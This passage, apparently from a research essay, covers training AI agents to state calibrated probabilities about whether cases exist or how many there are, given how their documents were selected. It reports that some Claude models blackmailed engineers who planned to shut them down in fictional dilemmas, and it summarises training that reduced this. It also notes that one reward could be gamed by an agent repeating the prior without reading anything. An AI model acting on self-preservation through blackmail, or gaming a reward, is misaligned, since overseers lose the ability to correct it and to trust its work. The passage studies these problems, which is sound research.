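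One approach is to reward a model when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pools answers to many questions and calculates a confidence cut-off for a chosen error rate. Right answers earn points if their confidence is above the cut-off and lose points if it is below, and wrong answers do the reverse. A model that always states the same confidence should gain nothing. For claims about a sample, confidence also has to change when the selection rule does, and only pairs of cases with different selection rules can test that directly.

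### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic encountered narrow learning in a different area. Some of its Claude models had behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who planned to shut the model down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training an older model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses in the training data also discussed the values at stake, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

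Training worked better with conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant explained what to do and why. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model improved as much on the test as it did with about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and it did better on the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered, since misconduct on the test was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

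This study was about ethical conduct, so applying it to claims about absence and frequency is conjecture. An agent could similarly learn what to say about clerks and piles of reports without learning to check how its own search results reached it. If explanations help here too, a trainer could add conversations in which a user needs advice about a sample. For example, a manager who has read 40 articles and found no hospital that diverts its calls might be about to announce that theirs will be the first. The assistant would explain which hospitals the articles could not have covered and suggest whom to ask. However, a model may need practice to work out a detection probability, even if persuasion is what it needs to behave well in a dilemma.

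### A proposed experiment

The following proposal, which none of the studies above carried out, would test whether training can teach an agent to use selection rules it has never seen.

The data would consist of 3,000 matched pairs about invented hospitals, conferences and product registers. The two examples in each pair have the same documents and question but different selection rules. The rules used in training are a full shuffle, relevant reports at the front, relevant reports at the back, and the top ten results of a ranked search. The questions ask whether something exists, whether a case is the only one, or how many cases there are. The starting probability varies from 10% to 90% and appears in the prompt, so that the agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer. In half of the pairs the agent receives the documents, and in the other half it has to search a closed collection.

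When the agent is given the documents, the trainer can calculate the correct probability *p* and give a reward of 1 − (*q* − *p*)² for a stated probability *q*, so that luck doesn't affect the reward. This reward would be wrong when the agent does its own searching, because an agent that read nothing and repeated the starting probability would get the full reward. Items where the agent searches should use the RLCR reward, which compares the answer with what is in the collection.

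For "how many" questions, the agent gives a 95% range. The trainer deducts a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the true number falls outside it, scaled to match the other rewards. This is a standard proper scoring rule for such ranges. In a region of 40 hospitals, the useless answer "0 to 40" loses 40 points before scaling. A range of 2 to 8 loses 6 points if it contains the true number and 46 if the true number is 9.

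For every item, the agent also writes a short report. It loses a point for each claim that is stronger than the evidence supports, and for each "unknown" where the evidence justifies "none".

All the groups start from the same model and get the same coverage details from their tools:

| Group | Training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, but the prompt explains the rules about coverage | To find out whether training adds anything to a good prompt |
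| B | All pairs, with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise | To measure the effect of the reward |
| C | Only the versions in which the right answer is "unknown", with the full reward | To measure the effect of one-sided examples |
| D | All pairs, with the full reward | The main treatment |
| E | As group D, plus conversations advising users about their samples | To test the conjecture about explanations |

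Each training group needs at least three runs, because Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs with identical settings sometimes ended very differently.

The main test uses 400 new pairs with selection rules absent from training. For example, the agent might see only hospitals that are still open, only reports written in one language, or only hospitals that replied to a survey. The test should also include subjects not in the training data, reports based on real documents, and ordinary questions with findable answers.

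Group D would fail if its accuracy on the new pairs was less than ten percentage points above group A's. With 400 pairs, chance alone should rarely produce a gap of more than seven points. Group D would also fail if its rate of answering "unknown" to complete evidence was more than five points above group A's, or if it ran at least a fifth fewer searches than group A in collections where further searching would have settled the question. A large improvement on the four trained rules would not make up for any of these results. If that improvement disappeared under the new rules, the agent would have learned only how to answer questions about the clerk, and its claims about real hospitals would be no more reliable than before.
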